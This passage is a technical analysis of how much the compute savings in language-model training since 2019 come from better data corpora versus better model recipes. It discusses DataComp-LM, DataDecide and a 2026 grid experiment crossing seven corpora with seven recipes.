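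To check the guess, Byrnes compared GPT-2 with nanochat, a recent open project that matches GPT-2 on reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73. He suggests that this 600-fold saving could be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from more efficient code and 8 from better data. GPT-2 was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat is trained on FineWeb-Edu, a carefully selected collection of educational pages.

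Byrnes chose the factor of 8, rather than measuring it, as one of four numbers that multiply to 600, and many other sets of four would give the same product. The corpus, model and hardware all changed between the two projects, so comparing them can't separate the effects of each, just as a progress regression on two models couldn't.

One reader objected that the MIT team had tested only six innovations, when the field had produced more than 40. The reader estimated that one of the untested innovations, an optimizer called Muon, gave a gain of about a factor of 2. A member of the MIT team replied that the paper covers 2012 to mid-2023, and that inventions such as Muon fall outside that period. This is a fair defense of the paper's figure of 3,360, but not of Byrnes's estimate, which runs to 2026. Byrnes allows a factor of 2 for the untested innovations, which could easily be too low.

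The same reader pointed out that Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model, matches Pythia and Cerebras-GPT on HellaSwag with roughly a tenth of the compute, and attributed this to better algorithms. Byrnes replied that Gopher's corpus contained 2.1 terabytes of books, compared with about 0.1 terabytes in the Pile, and that he could see no way to tell whether the books or DeepMind's methods explained the gain. Neither side can settle the question because nobody outside DeepMind has trained Pythia's design on Gopher's corpus.

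Byrnes also argues that the eight-month halving time in the 2024 regression is mostly an artifact of the transformer's growing advantage. Another reader doubted this because the sample contains many transformers of different sizes and dates. If later ones had been no better at equal compute, the regression should in principle have shown no progress after 2018. But the reader added that compute and date rise together so closely in the sample that the result would be very noisy.

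### Different corpora with the same model

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) set up a controlled contest in building training corpora. Participants select text from a pool of 240 trillion tokens of web pages, or mix in their own sources. They train a standard transformer with fixed settings at one of five compute budgets, from 2.0 × 10^19 to 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP. At a given budget, only the text changes, so any difference in results beyond random variation comes from the corpus.

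The researchers ran 416 baseline experiments. At the largest budget, with 7 billion parameters and about 280 billion tokens, changing only the quality filter raised accuracy on MMLU from 35% to 44%. Random guessing gives 25%, so the best filter nearly doubled the margin over guessing. That filter was a simple classifier that uses words and pairs of words as its input, trained on well-chosen examples of good and bad text.

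Every web corpus starts with software that extracts readable text from a page's code, and the choice of software also mattered. C4 and several other corpora use ready-made extractions. Replacing these with the output of better software raised the average score on 22 tests by at least 2.5 points. Two methods of removing duplicates gave almost identical results.

Gains in test points have to be converted into compute multipliers, and the conversions are less well controlled. Li and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on their best corpus, DCLM-Baseline, beat Llama 2 7B by 5 points on MMLU with a seventh of the compute. But Meta's training recipe was also different, so the gain can't all be attributed to the corpus. Gundlach's team interprets the controlled results to mean that most older web corpora are within a factor of 3 of one another, and notes a claimed tenfold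 gain for DCLM-Baseline. The limit of 3, which the team left out of its total, therefore describes older corpora better than the newest ones.

Rankings of corpora are fairly stable across scales. Li and colleagues compared ten methods of building a corpus at several compute budgets. Scores from models with about 400 million parameters correlated at 0.84 with scores from 7-billion-parameter models, and at 3 billion parameters the correlation was 0.98. This supports using small experiments to pick a corpus. It doesn't show that the best corpus saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, since the order can stay the same while the gaps shrink.

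Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) examined this stability with more corpora in *DataDecide*. They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 corpora, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. They planned to train every model on 100 tokens per parameter, with settings that depended only on its size. For models below 1 billion parameters, they stopped the runs with the second and third seeds after 25% of the compute budget. They scored the models on OLMES, a suite of ten multiple-choice benchmarks that includes MMLU and HellaSwag.

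The corpus that did better at 150 million parameters also did better at 1 billion in about 80% of comparisons. The 25 corpora form 300 pairs, so the order reversed in about 60 of them. Some of those reversals must be noise, because at 1 billion parameters the standard deviation between runs that differed only in their seed was as high as 2 percentage points for some corpora. If two corpora both vary that much and each has a single run, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, which is enough to hide many real differences.

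Magnusson and colleagues trained their own models because published ones differ in too many ways to show how the effect of data changes with scale. DataDecide and DataComp-LM both show that corpora matter a great deal at equal compute. But each uses one family of transformers, so neither shows whether model design matters more or less than the corpus, or whether a corpus that helps a 2025 model would have helped one from 2019.

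### Seven model recipes on seven corpora

The September 2026 experiment pairs each of seven model recipes with each of seven corpora, giving 49 combinations that form a single connected set. A model recipe is an architecture together with its training recipe. The experiment uses one recipe and one corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The corpora run from OpenWebText, which resembles GPT-2's own training text, to UltraFineWeb, whose creators trained a classifier to predict which text would improve a model.

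Training compute ranged from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, the upper end is enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. For each combination, the team tried several network sizes and used the loss on held-out text from the same corpus to find the best split between parameters and tokens. All the runs used GPT-2's tokenizer, a context of 2,048 tokens and the same batch size, so none of the differences can come from tokenizers or context lengths, whose effects are mixed into the date term in a regression.

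The team compared models by their OLMES average rather than by loss, because a model has an advantage in loss on text that resembles its own corpus. To calculate a multiplier, the team took the score that a reference recipe or corpus reached at a given budget, then found the smallest budget at which the newer one reached the same score. The table gives the gains from 2019 to 2025, with intervals of one standard deviation.

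| What changed | Compute multiplier over six years | Yearly multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 12.0 | 1.51 (1.45 to 1.57) |
| Model recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 (1.19 to 1.29) |
| Both | about 15 | 1.57 (1.49 to 1.65) |

The factor of 15 is the yearly rate of 1.57 compounded over six years. The team's main result is that data contributed 3.24 times as much as the model side, which is 12.0 divided by 3.7. Because multipliers compound, comparing their logarithms makes more sense, and on that scale the gain from data is 1.9 times as large.

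### How far the two gains overlap

The team concludes that the gains from data and model design are mostly independent. If they were, they would multiply to a saving of about 44-fold, but the measured joint saving is only a third of that. The experiment could have detected a 44-fold saving, because its smallest budget was a hundredth of the largest.

Part of the shortfall may be noise. Independent gains would give a yearly rate of 1.24 × 1.51, or 1.87, and the measured rate is 1.57. The difference is about 2.3 standard errors if the errors in the three yearly rates are unrelated, but they probably aren't, because the comparisons share some runs. The team also believes that its interval for the model side is too narrow. The two gains probably overlap, but a repeat of the experiment could find a smaller overlap.

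The evidence offered for independence comes from the OLMES scores of all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP. A model with one constant for each recipe and one for each corpus explained 88% of the variance. The other 12% contains interactions and noise, which the grid can't separate because each combination had only one run.

A figure this high can occur even when the two effects overlap substantially. Suppose the three multipliers in the table were all measured from the 2019 recipe on the 2019 corpus. The four corner combinations then have multipliers of 1, 3.7, 12 and 15. An additive fit to their logarithms explains about 94% of the variance, even though the joint gain of 15 is only about a third of the product of the separate gains. When the separate effects are large, they account for most of the variance whether or not they overlap.

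Data's share of the joint gain depends on which change is made first, as in the toy example with hybrid models. The shares below were not reported by the team. They are calculated from the published multipliers, again assuming that both gains were measured from the 2019 baseline.

| Order of the changes | Gain from data | Gain from model recipe | Data's share of the log gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus first, then model | 12.0 | 1.25 | 92% |
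| Model first, then corpus | about 4 | 3.7 | 52% |

Data's average share over the two orders, its Shapley value, is 72%. Its share is larger than architecture's in both orders, though only barely in the second.

In its written method, the team doesn't specify which corpus it held fixed to measure the 3.7-fold gain or which recipe it held fixed to measure the 12.0-fold gain. If it measured both gains against the 2025 versions, data's share still ranges from 52% to 92%, but the interaction has the opposite sign. The new corpus would give a 12-fold gain with the new recipe and only about a 4-fold gain with the old one, so the improvements would reinforce each other. The team may instead have measured the recipes on a corpus from the middle of the period, since one remark compares two recipes by their loss on FineWeb-Edu. In that case, the published multipliers don't set any limits on data's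 share. Scores for all four combinations of old and new corpus and recipe, at every budget, would resolve this.

Other experiments give mixed evidence about whether architecture and data interact. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes a small crossed test of a baseline network and a modified one, Untied-Grow, on FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu. The modified network had a slightly higher scaling exponent on both corpora: 0.1168 against 0.1113 on FineWeb, and 0.1146 against 0.1095 on FineWeb-Edu. By the same formula as for the LSTM, its advantage grows by about 11% with each tenfold increase in the baseline's compute on either corpus, so the effects of architecture and data were almost independent in this test. But this is an easy case, because FineWeb-Edu is a selection from FineWeb and the two differ much less than OpenWebText and UltraFineWeb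 do.

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) compares networks with and without an added component, called Canon layers, on identical batches of text. According to the paper, stronger data lets a model learn more skills within the same budget, which makes comparisons between architectures more meaningful. If so, a better architecture may help little on a poor corpus and more on a good one, and its multiplier would depend on the corpus as well as the architecture.

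### Small models and easy tests

The grid's largest budget is less than a thousandth of the compute that the biggest DataComp-LM runs used, so the grid could overstate how much better data helps large models. Small networks have little capacity, so junk in the corpus harms them more. A very large network may do better with a bigger corpus of lower average quality, because strict filtering leaves too little text and forces the developer to repeat it many times. The team raises this possibility and adds that developers now train models on up to 100 times as many tokens as the Chinchilla rule recommends, which makes the shortage worse.

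Small runs also hide some of the value of larger corpora. OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens, more than a run at the largest budget needs if it follows the 20-to-1 ratio, so a corpus a thousand times bigger gains no advantage from its size in this experiment. The 12.0 mostly measures how useful each token is, and the value of having trillions of tokens would appear only at much larger budgets.

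The grid could miss substantial gains from better models. Many inventions since 2019 keep large training runs from failing or make them fit on thousands of chips, and a network with 290 million parameters has few of these problems. The team thinks model research has contributed mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable, which a multiplier at fixed compute doesn't measure. *Physics of Language Models* reports that differences between carefully tuned architectures can nearly disappear even at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. By the 6ND formula, such a run takes about 78 times the grid's largest compute budget.

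If careful tuning can erase differences between architectures, as that finding suggests, some of the measured gain of 3.7 could come from uneven tuning. The team searched for good learning rates at five combinations of model size and token count and set the rest with a formula. Six of the recipes shared the formula's exponents, but OLMo 2 used settings that Ai2 had published for small models, so the newest recipe benefited from its developer's own tuning. Every recipe used the same batch size, whether or not that size suited it. The GPT-3 recipe became unstable on the Pile, with sudden spikes during training.

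The results for individual years are less orderly than the totals. The GPT-NeoX recipe did better than the GPT-2 recipe at the four smaller budgets but worse at the largest, even though it had a lower loss on FineWeb-Edu. The team suspects noise in the OLMES scores. It also extrapolated beyond the measured budgets to get its multipliers for GPT-NeoX and the Pile.

Models trained on the Pile did much worse on multiple-choice questions in ordinary English than models trained on the older OpenWebText. The Pile includes patents, legal opinions, computer code and parliamentary debates, which give little help with such questions. Yet the Pile easily beat filtered web pages in Gao and colleagues' experiment, which tested models on WikiText. The Pile was designed for variety, so it looks worse than an older corpus on a test that doesn't reward variety.

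The choice of test probably also favors the newest corpora. UltraFineWeb's classifier selects text that has been shown to improve models, and such a corpus should do well on questions like those in OLMES. Part of the 12.0 may therefore reflect a closer match between corpus and test. The team expects tests of coding or problem-solving to give very different numbers. A second grid scored on such tests would show how much of data's lead holds beyond OLMES.

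### Why the yearly rate is lower than in the regressions

The grid shows progress of 1.57-fold a year, far slower than the central estimate of about 3-fold from Ho and colleagues' 2024 regression. Over six years, the first rate compounds to 15-fold and the second to more than 700-fold. The two estimates aren't strictly incompatible, because the regression's interval starts at 1.5-fold a year.

The starting point explains some of the difference. The regression covers 2012 to 2023 and includes the move from recurrent networks to transformers, while the grid starts with GPT-2, which is already a transformer. The grid also uses the best split between parameters and tokens for every combination, so it can't measure the gain from the Chinchilla correction. Without those two changes, the total in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* falls from 3,360 to 2.6, compared with the grid's figure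 of 3.7 for the model side. These figures are reasonably close given the differences in period, scale and test, and both suggest that other changes to the model side have reduced the compute needed by only a small factor.

But the starting point can't explain everything, because comparisons between transformers also show faster progress. Ho's essay for Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI released about five years later. The two used the same amount of training compute, but the newer one does much better on MMLU. Ho converts the difference into a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year. Both models are much larger than any in the grid.

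Scale is one possible reason. If some improvements since 2019 save more compute in larger runs, as the transformer did, a grid of tiny models will understate them. Gundlach's team found almost no such effect for the four components in its retro transformer, but it never tested mixture-of-experts or the newer optimizers this way. The small crossed test of Untied-Grow did find a growing advantage, but it grew only 11% with each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, doubling the advantage would take more than a millionfold increase in compute.

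The other likely reason is that the grid leaves out some kinds of data. Most of its corpora are selections from the same public web crawl. They don't include material that companies paid experts to write, and the team didn't study synthetic text, which developers now use widely. OpenAI hasn't published gpt-oss-20b's corpus, but as a commercial model from 2025, it was probably trained on both. It may also have been trained on many exam questions.

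If the missing progress depends on scale, much of it may belong to the model side, which would mean the grid overstates data's share; the grid understates that share if the progress comes from expert-written and synthetic text. Training the four corner combinations at 10^21 FLOP, a hundred times the largest budget so far, would test the first explanation directly. Testing the second would require a corpus that no developer has yet released.
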